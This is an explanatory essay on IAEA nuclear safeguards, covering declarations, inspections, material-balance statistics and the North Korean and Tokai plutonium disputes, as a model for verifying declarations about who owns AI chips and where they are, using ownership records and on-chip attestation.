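# IAEA nuclear safeguards as a model for checking declarations about AI chips

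## Nuclear safeguards and the two kinds of evidence about AI chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. Governments founded it in 1957, within the United Nations family, to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and make sure that this did not feed weapons programmes. *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role* (Madden, 2026), written by a safeguards evaluator at the agency, defines IAEA safeguards as technical measures to verify that states do not divert material from peaceful activities to nuclear weapons. A state declares what it has, and the agency's inspectors test the declaration against evidence that the state does not control.

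That method interests people who work on AI governance because a government that limits where AI chips may go needs some way of learning where they went. Training and running the most capable AI models takes large numbers of these specialised processors, and the United States has controlled exports of the most powerful ones since 2022. Proposals for tracking the chips draw on two kinds of evidence: records of who owns each chip, and signed messages from the chips themselves. Chip tracking consists mostly of proposals and early tools, whereas nuclear safeguards have run for more than half a century, with a public record of successes and failures.

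### What states agree to

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises never to acquire such weapons, and Article III obliges it to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The treaty contains no inspection procedure, so each non-nuclear-weapon state concludes a separate treaty-level agreement with the IAEA, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which sets out what the state must report and what inspectors may do. The agreement is "comprehensive" because it covers all of this material, so the state cannot choose which plants to show inspectors.

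Under the standard text of these agreements, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, for example 8 kg of plutonium. Safeguards do not aim to prevent diversion, and inspectors cannot stop a government that is determined to remove fuel from a storage pond. The system lets other governments learn of the removal while they still have time to respond, and the prospect of that response is supposed to deter diversion.

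The IAEA aims for credible assurance, meaning enough evidence for a government with no reason to trust its neighbour to reasonably rely on the result. It can't offer certainty, because inspectors often measure only a sample of the items in a store, every instrument has some error, and inspectors don't visit a building that nobody outside the country knows about.

Two other kinds of agreement cover less. Under an item-specific agreement, the IAEA safeguards only the facilities, material or equipment that the agreement names. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have agreements of this type. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which each state offers a list of civilian facilities and the agency chooses some of them to inspect. A chip register that contained only the chips a company chose to enter would be limited in scope like a voluntary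 offer agreement, however good the checks on each entry were.

### A year at one power station

An imaginary non-nuclear-weapon state has a single power reactor that runs on imported fuel. The fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of metal rods several metres long, and each assembly has its own serial number. Accounting at such a plant mostly means counting and identifying objects. It is much harder at a factory that handles uranium powder, for both the operator and the inspectors. The reactor is therefore the closest nuclear equivalent to a hall full of chips.

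The cycle begins before any fuel arrives. The state sends the IAEA design information about the plant, including its layout, the type of fuel, the routes material will take in and out, and how the operator will keep track of it. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings, and the agency works out where it will want cameras and seals. It prefers to plan these while the plant is still being designed. Madden describes a policy called Safeguards by Design, which encourages designers to allow for verification from the start and so lowers the risk of expensive refitting later. Chip designers face a stricter version of the same problem, because a chip's circuits are fixed when it leaves the factory. Software can add functions afterwards, but a verifier who needs a hardware feature has to ask for it years ahead.

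Once the plant is running, the operator logs every assembly that arrives, moves or leaves. A national authority collects these logs. The NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, explains in its safeguards tutorial that this national accounting system measures what facilities receive, produce, ship or lose and compiles a report of the country's holdings, which the state submits to the IAEA as its declaration. Up to this point, all the information comes from the country being inspected.

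Every 12 or 18 months, the operator shuts the reactor down, moves the most heavily used assemblies to a cooling pond and loads fresh ones. An inspector visits then, because the reactor vessel is open and the fuel is visible. The inspector counts the assemblies in the core and the pond and compares their serial numbers with the operator's list. A serial number proves little by itself, since anyone can engrave one on a dummy assembly. So the inspector also looks into the pond through a device that detects the faint glow that intensely radioactive fuel produces in water. The glow is a physical property of the material and would be very hard to fake.

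Before leaving, the inspector seals the closed reactor and checks the camera that watches the pond. The seal will show if someone opens the reactor during the following year, though it isn't a strong lock. If the seal is intact and the camera images are unbroken, the IAEA can carry last year's count forward without repeating it. The IAEA calls this unbroken evidence "continuity of knowledge".

The results go to Vienna, where evaluators combine them with everything else the agency knows about the country. They draw one conclusion for the whole state rather than one for each plant, and the IAEA publishes the conclusions the following year in its Safeguards Statement. For example, the United Arab Emirates runs a nuclear power plant at Barakah. Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the country received the agency's highest level of assurance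 for the fourth year running, based on information the state submitted and the IAEA's own inspections and analysis.

Most states do not reach that level. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and its conclusions depended on the type of agreement and how far its evaluation had progressed. The Additional Protocol in the table is a further agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access so it can look for undeclared activity.

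| States | Agreement | The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| 61 | Comprehensive, with Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of possible undeclared material continuing |
| 31 | Comprehensive, without Additional Protocol | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
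| 15 | Comprehensive, with an old-style small quantities protocol | None |
| 3 | Item-specific | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| 5 | Voluntary offer | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

The fifteen states without a conclusion are among those with the least to inspect. A small quantities protocol simplifies safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original 1974 text was a weakness in the system, because it limited what the agency could find out, and approved a stricter one. The agency has since stopped drawing conclusions for states that keep the old text. Without accusing these states of anything, it declines to vouch for them because it lacks the means to check, even where diversion seems very unlikely.

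According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) delivered to the IAEA's board in June 2026, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, the same number as a year earlier. It adds that the agency was still evaluating 63 other states that had the Additional Protocol.

### Three streams of information

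IAEA evaluators sort what they know about a state into three streams. The first is what the state supplies, which includes design information, accounting reports and, where an Additional Protocol is in force, wider declarations about research, mining and manufacturing. The second is what the agency finds through its own work, including inspectors' counts and measurements, seals, camera images and samples for laboratory analysis. The third is everything else, including commercial satellite images, scientific papers, trade data, press reports and information from other governments. Evaluators compare the streams and look for disagreements. For example, a state may submit flawless accounts for a plant while a satellite image shows a new, undeclared building beside it.

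The latest figures come from a video shown at the opening of the IAEA's four-yearly safeguards conference in November 2026, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked over 24,000 seals, kept just under 1,400 cameras in service, took almost 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images from commercial suppliers. The number of states with safeguards agreements in force rises slowly as new agreements take effect. The IAEA counted 191 in mid-2025, and Madden gives 192 for July 2026.

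The IAEA says it verified over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2024, with a little more than 3,000 verification activities among them. Inspectors therefore visited the average site two or three times that year, though some plants need far more attention than a single reactor does. Inspectors are absent from most sites most of the time, so the IAEA relies on devices they leave behind, such as seals. In 2025, seals outnumbered field verifications by about eight to one.

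Iran shows how little the agency can conclude when it cannot collect its own evidence. The IAEA (2026) reported to its board in June that for almost a year it had had no access to any of the declared Iranian facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025. It had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had returned only to the power reactor at Bushehr. The Jerusalem Post's *Watchdog unable to verify Iran’s nuclear program for over a year* reports that in September the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, still described the lack of information as a serious proliferation concern. Iran had declared this uranium and inspectors had verified it in the past, but that is not enough to support a conclusion about where it is now. For 2025, the agency drew no conclusion about the material at several of the facilities.

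Ukraine is a milder case. The IAEA also could not verify some of the material Ukraine had declared, because of conditions outside the country's control, and it withheld its highest assurance. But according to the EEAS statement, inspectors' other work still allowed the agency to reach a more limited conclusion for the year, and it found no indications of a proliferation concern. The IAEA therefore distinguishes between being unable to check material and finding something wrong. A scheme for chips would need to make the same distinction, because chips will fail to respond for many ordinary reasons.

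### Two kinds of evidence about a chip

An ownership record is a filed statement of who holds an AI chip and where, including notices of sale, transfer and disposal, much like a vehicle register. Parts of this record already exist in private hands, because manufacturers know what they sold and to whom, exporters keep licence papers, and data centre operators keep lists of their equipment. A proper ownership record would combine these parts into one continuous history for each chip and require each holder to keep it current. In nuclear safeguards terms, the record is a declaration. The party under inspection supplies it, so until someone tests it, it is only as reliable as that party.

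In on-chip attestation, a verifier queries a chip over a network, and the chip returns a digitally signed answer about its identity or state. If the design is sound, only that chip could have produced the signature. Location attestation adds evidence of where the chip is. A verifier could query thousands of chips in an afternoon without sending inspectors to the site. In the nuclear comparison, the signed reply takes the place of an inspector's measurement, such as an observation of the glow from spent fuel in a cooling pond. Whether it is an adequate substitute is open to dispute, because the chip sits on the premises of the party whose declaration it is supposed to test.

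Public discussion of an "IAEA for AI" tends to be about the politics of who would found such a body and which governments would submit to it. A narrower, prior question is whether signed replies from chips can test ownership records the way inspectors test a state's accounts.

Suppose a company declares 1,000 chips in one data centre. A verifier queries all of them, and 990 return valid signatures from roughly the right place. This is good evidence that those 990 chips exist, work and are about where the company said. The other ten may be broken, switched off, in a crate or in another country, and the verifier can't tell which from the lack of a reply. Unlike plutonium, which inspectors can weigh in a vault, a chip without power provides no evidence to a remote verifier, so someone has to go and look for the ten chips or the company has to explain why they didn't reply.

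Now suppose the company has another 200 chips in the next building and left them out of its filing. A verifier working from the company's list would never query those chips, and the 990 good replies would not reveal them. Or suppose the company filed all its chips correctly, then sold them to another firm without reporting the sale, and the new owner left them running in the same racks. Every signature would still be valid and every location would still match, because a chip can sign for its identity and perhaps its location, but not for who owns it. The ownership line in the record would be false, and only a contract, a payment or a witness could show that.

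## Declarations: what is claimed, by whom, and why the claim comes first

A declaration is a formal statement by the inspected party of what it holds, where, and what has changed. A company that leaves 200 chips out of its declaration or hides a sale has therefore made a false statement, and a verifier who finds out can hold it accountable.

A declaration differs from a licence, an internal record and a measurement. A licence gives permission, so an export licence for 500 chips allows a firm to ship them but is not evidence that it did. An operator keeps an internal record, such as a data centre's asset list, for its own use and can change it without telling anyone. A measurement is evidence about the object itself, whoever collects it, and does not commit the owner to anything. Examples are an inspector's reading from a can of plutonium and a signed reply from a chip.

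### What a state has to report

The IAEA issued the standard text for comprehensive safeguards agreements as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. The text is a template for negotiation, and a state's duties begin when its own agreement enters into force.

The text separates records from reports. Records stay at the plant for at least five years. They cover every change in the amount of nuclear material held, the measurements behind every count, the calibration of the instruments and any later corrections. The state must base its reports to the IAEA on these records. Inspectors may read both and check that they agree, so an operator who wants to falsify a report also has to falsify many of the supporting records.

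States report nuclear material by material balance area, a defined area where the operator can measure all the material that crosses the boundary and count all the material inside. Each entry covers a batch, which is a portion of material that the operator handles as one unit and can describe with a single set of measurements.

| Report | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect | All nuclear material under the agreement, as it stood on the last day of that month |
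| Inventory change report | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened or came to light | Each batch, the date, the area it left and the area or recipient it went to |
| Material balance report | 30 days after a physical inventory | Opening count, increases, decreases, the resulting book figure, closing count and the difference |
| Physical inventory listing | Attached to the material balance report | Every batch present, listed separately |
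| Special report | Without delay | A possible loss above an agreed limit, or a change in containment that makes unauthorised removal possible |

The IAEA uses the initial report to build one inventory for the whole country, which it then updates with later reports and its own findings. Inventory change reports record increases and decreases between physical counts, using set categories. Increases include imports and plutonium newly produced in a reactor, while decreases include exports, waste, accidental loss and theft. A short note explains each change and describes the operator's plans, especially when it will take its next physical inventory. The reporting deadlines would be loose for AI chips, which can cross the world in a day. A transfer on 1 March need not be reported to the IAEA until 30 April.

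The material balance report compares the books with what the operator found, and any difference is the material unaccounted for. The attached listing breaks down the closing figure by batch. The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* (2001) gives the listing its own form and treats it as a separate type of report.

States may correct their reports, but each correction must identify the entry it changes, so the original claim stays visible. Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state the book inventory for each area, which is the amount that should be there according to the reports. The state and the IAEA can then find any disagreement over the running total long before an inspector arrives.

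### From the operator to Vienna

The operator's staff know what is in a fuel store, but the state answers to the IAEA for it. Every comprehensive safeguards agreement therefore requires a national accounting system to link the two, usually run by a government authority.

The United States opens only selected civilian facilities to the IAEA, but its published rules show how reports pass from operator to government to the IAEA. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives an operator 20 days to send in its initial inventory report. The model agreement gives a state 30 days, so a government on that timetable has some time to check the operator's report for mistakes. Slides from the Department of Energy (2016) describe the forms facilities use to enter their data in a national database. The NRC, the country's nuclear regulator, can require an operator to clarify any report in writing, normally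 within 20 days.

This arrangement makes the state responsible for an operator's mistakes. It also saves the IAEA work, because the model agreement requires the agency to make full use of the national system and avoid duplicating it. A state with good accounts can expect fewer routine inspections. When the agency decides how often to inspect a plant, it considers how promptly the state reports, how well the reports have matched the agency's own measurements, and how independent the national system is of the operators.

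A national authority can catch an operator who is cheating the government, but because it belongs to that government, it is little help if the government itself is cheating. The agreement therefore requires IAEA verification to include the agency's own measurements and observations, however good the state's system is.

### Why the claim comes first

A declaration gives inspectors specific statements to test. An inspector who weighs the cylinders in a uranium store without a declaration ends up with a list of weights and nothing to compare them with. If the state has declared that cylinder 14 holds 2,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4%, weighing that cylinder can show that the declaration is wrong. The declaration also supplies a list from which to draw a random sample, so the inspector can learn something about a thousand cylinders by checking thirty.

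It also matters that the declaration comes before the inspection. A state that files first has to commit to an account before it knows which items the inspectors will pick or what their instruments can detect. If it could wait for the results, it could change its account to fit them.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that even false declarations are useful, because they force a dishonest state to tell much more detailed lies. If Russia reports how many missiles it keeps at each base, inspecting a single base can expose a false report, whereas exposing a false national total would require knowing about many of the bases. States also contradict themselves by accident. In Baker's example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave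 the purpose as acid filtration.

The claim also comes first for a legal reason. The agreement obliges the state to report all its nuclear material, so leaving some out is a breach, and the IAEA does not have to prove that anyone meant to build a bomb with it. In practice the agency can't treat every wrong entry as a breach. Hans Blix, its director general from 1981 to 1997, told the UN Security Council in a briefing that the agency finds many reporting errors and normally clears them up by looking more closely (IAEA, 1993). It usually responds to a false entry by asking about it, and its next step depends on the answer.

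### North Korea's hundred grams

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) records that the agreement was nearly five years late. It took effect on 10 April 1992, and the IAEA received North Korea's initial report on 4 May, well before the deadline.

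Before this report, the IAEA had officially known of one small research reactor and a related test assembly. North Korea now listed a second working reactor, two much larger ones under construction, a fuel factory and a "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was in fact a reprocessing plant, where plutonium is chemically separated from used reactor fuel. According to Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, officials put the plant's entire output at about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. They said it all came from one campaign in spring 1990 that used a few damaged fuel rods from the second reactor.

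That claim specified a quantity, a date, a number of campaigns and a source for the fuel. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust inside the glove boxes, which are the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in Austria, elsewhere in Europe and in the United States then tested the claim in several ways.

One method estimates how long ago plutonium was chemically separated. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is roughly *e*^(λ*t*) − 1, where λ is the decay rate, about 0.048 per year. That gives about 5 atoms of americium per 100 of plutonium-241 after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. If all the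 dust had come from one campaign in 1990, it should all have been the same age. Albright reports that the results pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The laboratories also compared the isotopes in the declared plutonium with those in the traces of plutonium left in the declared waste. If both came from the same fuel rods, the proportions of plutonium-239, 240 and 241 should have matched. The share of plutonium-240 differed, which implied that the plant had processed other rods as well. The IAEA also calculated from these data that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea said, and therefore that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared.

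Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match". Somewhere there should be waste to go with the declared plutonium, and plutonium to go with the declared waste. The analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Albright describes two scenarios the inspectors considered. If the extra fuel came from the old research reactor, it would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. If it came from the newer reactor, it could have yielded several kilograms, which begins to approach the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

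North Korea said that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not allowed properly for uneven irradiation of the fuel. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies. The explanations did not account for the glove boxes, and North Korea produced few operating records to support them.

Waste was the best remaining evidence because it is hard to hide. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix estimated that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite photographs, which Fischer says came from the United States, showed two apparent waste stores near the plant, neither of them listed in the initial report. One was a building with its lower storey hidden under landscaping, and the other was a site covered with earth and planted with trees.

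On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection, a visit beyond the routine ones, to take samples at both places and obtain historical records. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. On 12 March it announced it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council.

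The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) bases that finding on North Korea's refusal to give access to information and places, rather than on the initial report being false. The refusal was much easier to establish, because the agency could not prove how much plutonium was missing or where it had gone. But it could show that the samples did not match the declaration, which gave it grounds to ask for more information and access.

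The laboratories found plutonium of several ages, which contradicted North Korea's declaration that it had separated plutonium in a single campaign, in 1990. Without that declaration, the finding would not have been odd, because the plant was built to separate plutonium.

Claims about the past also become harder to test as evidence disappears. When North Korea unloaded the newer reactor in spring 1994, the IAEA wanted to take a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core to establish whether the fuel had been there since 1986. North Korea refused to let the agency select the rods and emptied the core quickly, so the IAEA lost the chance to check. Fischer notes that at the end of 1995 the agency still could not verify that the initial report was complete.

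### What a chip declaration would contain

No international body collects declarations of AI chips, so everything here is a proposal. In an appendix, Baker sketches a hypothetical agreement, explicitly not as a policy recommendation. States would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and of the machines that make them. Inspectors could then pick identifiers at random from the list for one data centre, ask the operator for access to those chips, and check whether they were there.

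In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report" based on the physical inventory listing. An AI developer or data centre operator would list all the hardware in use at a site, including chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and submit the list in confidence to a central authority. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no authority has the power to demand such a report.

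Neither list mentions who owns the chips. Krawec's also covers only hardware "in use", so a crate of spares would fall outside it, and spares are exactly what a remote query can't find. A declaration that could serve as an ownership record needs at least these six fields:

| Field | What the declarer states | Nearest nuclear entry | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which individual chip this is, tied to the key it signs with | Batch identification | Signed reply, maker's production list |
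| Model | Type and technical specifications | Element and isotopic composition | Signed reply, physical examination |
| Holder | Who owns the chip and, if different, who has it | Recipient of a transfer | Contracts, payments, witnesses |
| Site | Building and address | Material balance area | Location attestation, a visit |
| Status | In service, spare, in transit, under repair, destroyed or lost | Type of inventory change | Signed reply, a visit, repair or scrap records |
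| Date | The day for which the entry is true, and the day of any change | Date of the inventory change | Shipping papers, system logs |

The identifier needs the most care because a number printed on a circuit board is easy to copy, and a repair shop may move a chip from one board to another. The entry therefore has to refer to something inside the chip that a verifier can challenge. The holder field needs two names because the company that owns a chip is often not the one that runs it.

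Declaring each chip's status can help the verifier find out why a chip does not reply. In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 chips failed to reply, and the verifier could not tell why. If the company had already declared six of them as spares in a named storeroom and four as under repair at a named workshop, the verifier would have ten statements to check. "In service" is also a claim, since it implies that the chip should reply. Because the declaration is dated, the company cannot explain away every mismatch by saying that the chip moved yesterday.

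It is less clear how much of Krawec's longer list to include. The model nuclear agreement limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs, and a full inventory of a data centre would reveal a lot about how a company builds its systems. But the North Korean case depended on two declared things, plutonium and waste, that had to match. Chips and servers could be compared in the same way. If each server holds eight chips, 1,000 chips fill 125 servers, so a company that declares 150 servers would have to explain the difference. To hide 200 chips, it would also have to leave out 25 servers and their share of the network and cooling equipment. The declaration should probably include a count of servers but not a parts list for the memory.

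### Who should file it

Baker puts the duty on states and Krawec puts it on companies. Each party in the supply chain knows something that the others don't:

- The maker knows every chip it has produced and can supply the identifiers, but it may lose sight of a chip after the first sale.
- The seller knows the customer and the delivery date, and nothing about a later resale.
- The owner knows who has legal title, though an investor that leases out its chips may not know which building they are in.
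- The data centre operator can walk up to the rack and look, but may have no idea who owns the equipment its customers have installed.
- The state can compel all of these to report and punish them if they lie, but it has no first-hand knowledge of its own.

The nuclear arrangement suggests that the data centre operator would declare site and status, the owner would declare title, and a national authority would combine the two declarations and be responsible for the result. The chip maker's production list is more useful for checking the declaration than as part of it, because the maker is usually not the party under inspection. The list would lose this advantage if the maker were helping a customer evade export controls.

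Declarations need to go to a body above the national authority only if the scheme is meant to check governments as well as companies. A government that wants to stop companies from smuggling chips can read the declarations itself. If other governments also want to know what that government is doing with its own chips, they need a verifier outside it, as they do with uranium.

### Sensor data without a claim

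Because chips can report on themselves, a verifier could query every chip it can reach and keep a live map of the replies instead of requiring declarations. The map would be more current than monthly filings and would require no forms, but it would show only the chips the verifier can reach.

But a map showing 990 chips proves only that at least 990 exist. The verifier can't say that ten are missing, because nobody claimed there were 1,000. If another 40 disappear from the map next month, the company can say it scrapped, sold or stored them, choosing whichever story is hardest to check. Since nobody has made a false statement, the verifier has no discrepancy to take to a regulator, only a change in a data feed.

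Some rules work without declarations, because the rule itself supplies the statement to test. If a government bans a certain chip from a certain country, one authentic reply from such a chip in that country is evidence of a breach, whatever anyone declared. Arms control offers a precedent in the early treaties Baker describes between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited missiles and left each side to check the other by satellite, without exchanging inventories. Later treaties added declarations of the number, type and location of the limited weapons, with inspectors to check them. Missile silos are visible from orbit, but nobody can see who owns a chip, so a verifier has nothing to test until somebody names the owner.

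## The material balance: comparing the books with a count

Once a holder has filed a declaration, a verifier can compare the book inventory with a physical count, which safeguards accountants call closing the material balance. The arithmetic is the same for plutonium and AI chips, but a shortfall of 60 chips in a data centre is much stronger evidence of removal than a shortfall of 60 kg of plutonium at a large reprocessing plant.

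### The equation and its error

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) writes the balance for one material balance area as:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period.
- X is the sum of all increases, such as deliveries.
- Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments, waste and radioactive decay.
- PE is the physical inventory at the end of the period.

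The first three terms give the book inventory, and MUF stands for material unaccounted for. A store that starts the year with 500 kg, receives 120 kg, ships 100 kg and ends with 517 kg has a MUF of 3 kg. A negative MUF means the operator counted more material than the book inventory.

The closing count for one period is also the opening count for the next. If the operator overlooks 3 kg in the December count and finds it a year later, the first balance shows a loss of 3 kg and the second a gain of 3 kg. Accountants therefore also add up MUF over several periods. The intermediate counts cancel out in that sum, while a steady loss adds to it every period.

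In plants that handle material as powder, liquid or gas, MUF is almost never exactly zero, because every term in the equation is a measurement. To find the plutonium in a tank of dissolved fuel, for example, the operator multiplies the volume of liquid by the concentration in a sample, and both figures have errors. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random errors, which scatter readings around the true value, but not systematic errors, which push every reading the same way. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, describe a systematic error at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in northern Japan. The main input tank had sheathed tubes for measuring the pressure of the liquid. During testing, air collected under the sheaths and distorted the readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great cost.

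Some material also sticks to the equipment. Powder settles in cracks, corners and pores, where nobody can weigh it. Safeguards accountants call this "holdup". It is still in the building, but it adds to MUF until someone measures it or cleans it out.

The standard deviation of MUF, written σ, describes how far from zero the figure would typically fall through measurement error alone. If the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add:

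σ² = σ(PB)² + σ(X)² + σ(Y)² + σ(PE)²

All four signs are positive because an error in a subtracted figure adds just as much uncertainty as an error in an added one.

A significance test starts by assuming that nothing is missing. If so, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, MUF will fall within 2σ of zero about 95% of the time and within 3σ about 99.7% of the time. The IAEA usually sets its limits at 2σ or 3σ, depending on how many false alarms it will accept, and a MUF outside them needs an explanation other than measurement error. A MUF inside the limits is consistent with nothing being missing but does not prove it.

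### Eight tonnes of plutonium a year

The glossary lists the uncertainty the IAEA expects when different kinds of plant close their balance, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. The standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. It is 4% for scrap stores and 25% for waste stores.

A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, with about 1% plutonium in it, handles 8,000 kg of plutonium. One per cent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Suppose the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and look only for losses. They then set the alarm at 1.645σ, which is 132 kg. A real loss of exactly 132 kg would trigger it only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to reduce the apparent loss as to increase it. To trigger it 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645σ larger:

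(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is almost 33 significant quantities. The IAEA once used the same formula to set its accounting goals, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). The paper cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that put the figure for Rokkasho at 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

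If someone removed 8 kg of plutonium from this plant, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything. The annual balance therefore provides almost no evidence of whether a single bomb's worth is missing.

Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues that since the attacks of September 2001 people should accept more false alarms in return for better detection. At a plant this size the gain would be small, because even if inspectors accepted a false alarm one year in five, the smallest loss they could expect to catch would fall only from 263 kg to about 200 kg. To catch a loss of 8 kg under the original settings, they would need a σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, put the uncertainty of the IAEA's best chemical analysis in the late 1990s at 0.1% to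 1%, and that of instruments that measure radiation from outside a container at 1% to 10%.

Actual plants may do slightly better than the glossary's figure. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that Shirley Johnson, who had led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, considered an overall uncertainty of 0.7% to 0.8% there. She said this would still be far from meeting the 8 kg goal. At 0.7%, inspectors could expect to catch only a loss of about 184 kg or more. There is no recent operating record to compare with this estimate, because reprocessing yielded no additional plutonium for Japan in 2025, according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association.

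One remedy is to close the balance more often, so that less material passes through between counts. The example plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium in a week. One per cent of that gives a weekly σ of 1.5 kg, so a sudden loss of about 5 kg would be detectable if the plant could measure its contents perfectly. Miller reached a similar result, but Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators instead use near-real-time accountancy, measuring or estimating the contents of each vessel while the plant keeps running. Inspectors at Rokkasho planned to verify this inventory about every ten days. The method works best against sudden removals. Someone who took 8 kg over 50 weeks would remove only 160 g a week, about a tenth of the weekly σ.

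Johnson and her co-author Michael Ehinger, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, write that everyone involved had always known that measurements would not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity from a plant like Rokkasho. The IAEA and Japan therefore added more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems, about 70 cameras and an on-site laboratory. Many of these devices follow the material from one stage to the next and check whether the plant is running as its operator declared. Removing plutonium means opening valves, moving liquid or carrying containers, and inspectors may notice those actions even when the amount is too small to show up in the balance.

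In its guidance for designers of reprocessing plants, the IAEA says the additional measures are needed mainly because relying on measurements alone would take huge resources. But more money alone would probably not bring the error down from 1% to 0.03%, because taking more samples reduces random error but not systematic error. Kuperman and colleagues conclude that countries should not build more of these plants until safeguards can meet their own detection goals. They disagree with Johnson about how useful the extra devices are, but they all agree that the material balance is weak.

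A balance can reveal a very large loss, though sometimes slowly. At the British reprocessing plant THORP, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, which collected inside the plant. Several safety detectors were faulty, and the leak went unnoticed for eight months, until the company's safeguards accountants saw in March 2005 that their figures for incoming fuel no longer agreed.

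### Seventy kilograms in the glove boxes

The best-known dispute over MUF concerned a factory at Tokai, Japan, that opened in October 1988 and made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium powder. Its technicians handled the powder in 17 glove boxes. In May 1994, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reported that the designers had expected about 1.5 kg of material to stick inside each box, for a total holdup of about 25 kg. An inspection in 1990 put the holdup at about 20 kg, and by 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg.

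This was far more than measurement error could explain. The Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, put the amount at 10% of the plant's annual throughput, which implies that the plant handled roughly 700 kg a year. At the glossary's figure of 0.5% for plutonium fuel factories, σ would be about 3.5 kg a year. The balance had revealed a discrepancy, and the remaining question was whether all the plutonium was really in the glove boxes.

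The operator, a state corporation called PNC, had developed a system with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to measure the holdup without opening the boxes. Its uncertainty was about 15%, or more than 10 kg of the 69 kg. Lyman explains that even if all 69 kg was in the boxes, the IAEA could not use these readings to rule out, with 95% confidence, that someone had taken at least 8 kg. The agency wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, take out the powder and analyse it chemically, but PNC resisted.

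On 9 May 1994 the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public. A spokesman for Japan's foreign ministry replied that the plutonium was "not 'missing' at all". Yukiya Amano, a ministry official who later became head of the IAEA, said that Japan had told the agency everything. Jinzaburo Takagi, a prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power, also doubted that any plutonium had left the plant, but warned that other countries might suspect it had if the IAEA could not establish where it was.

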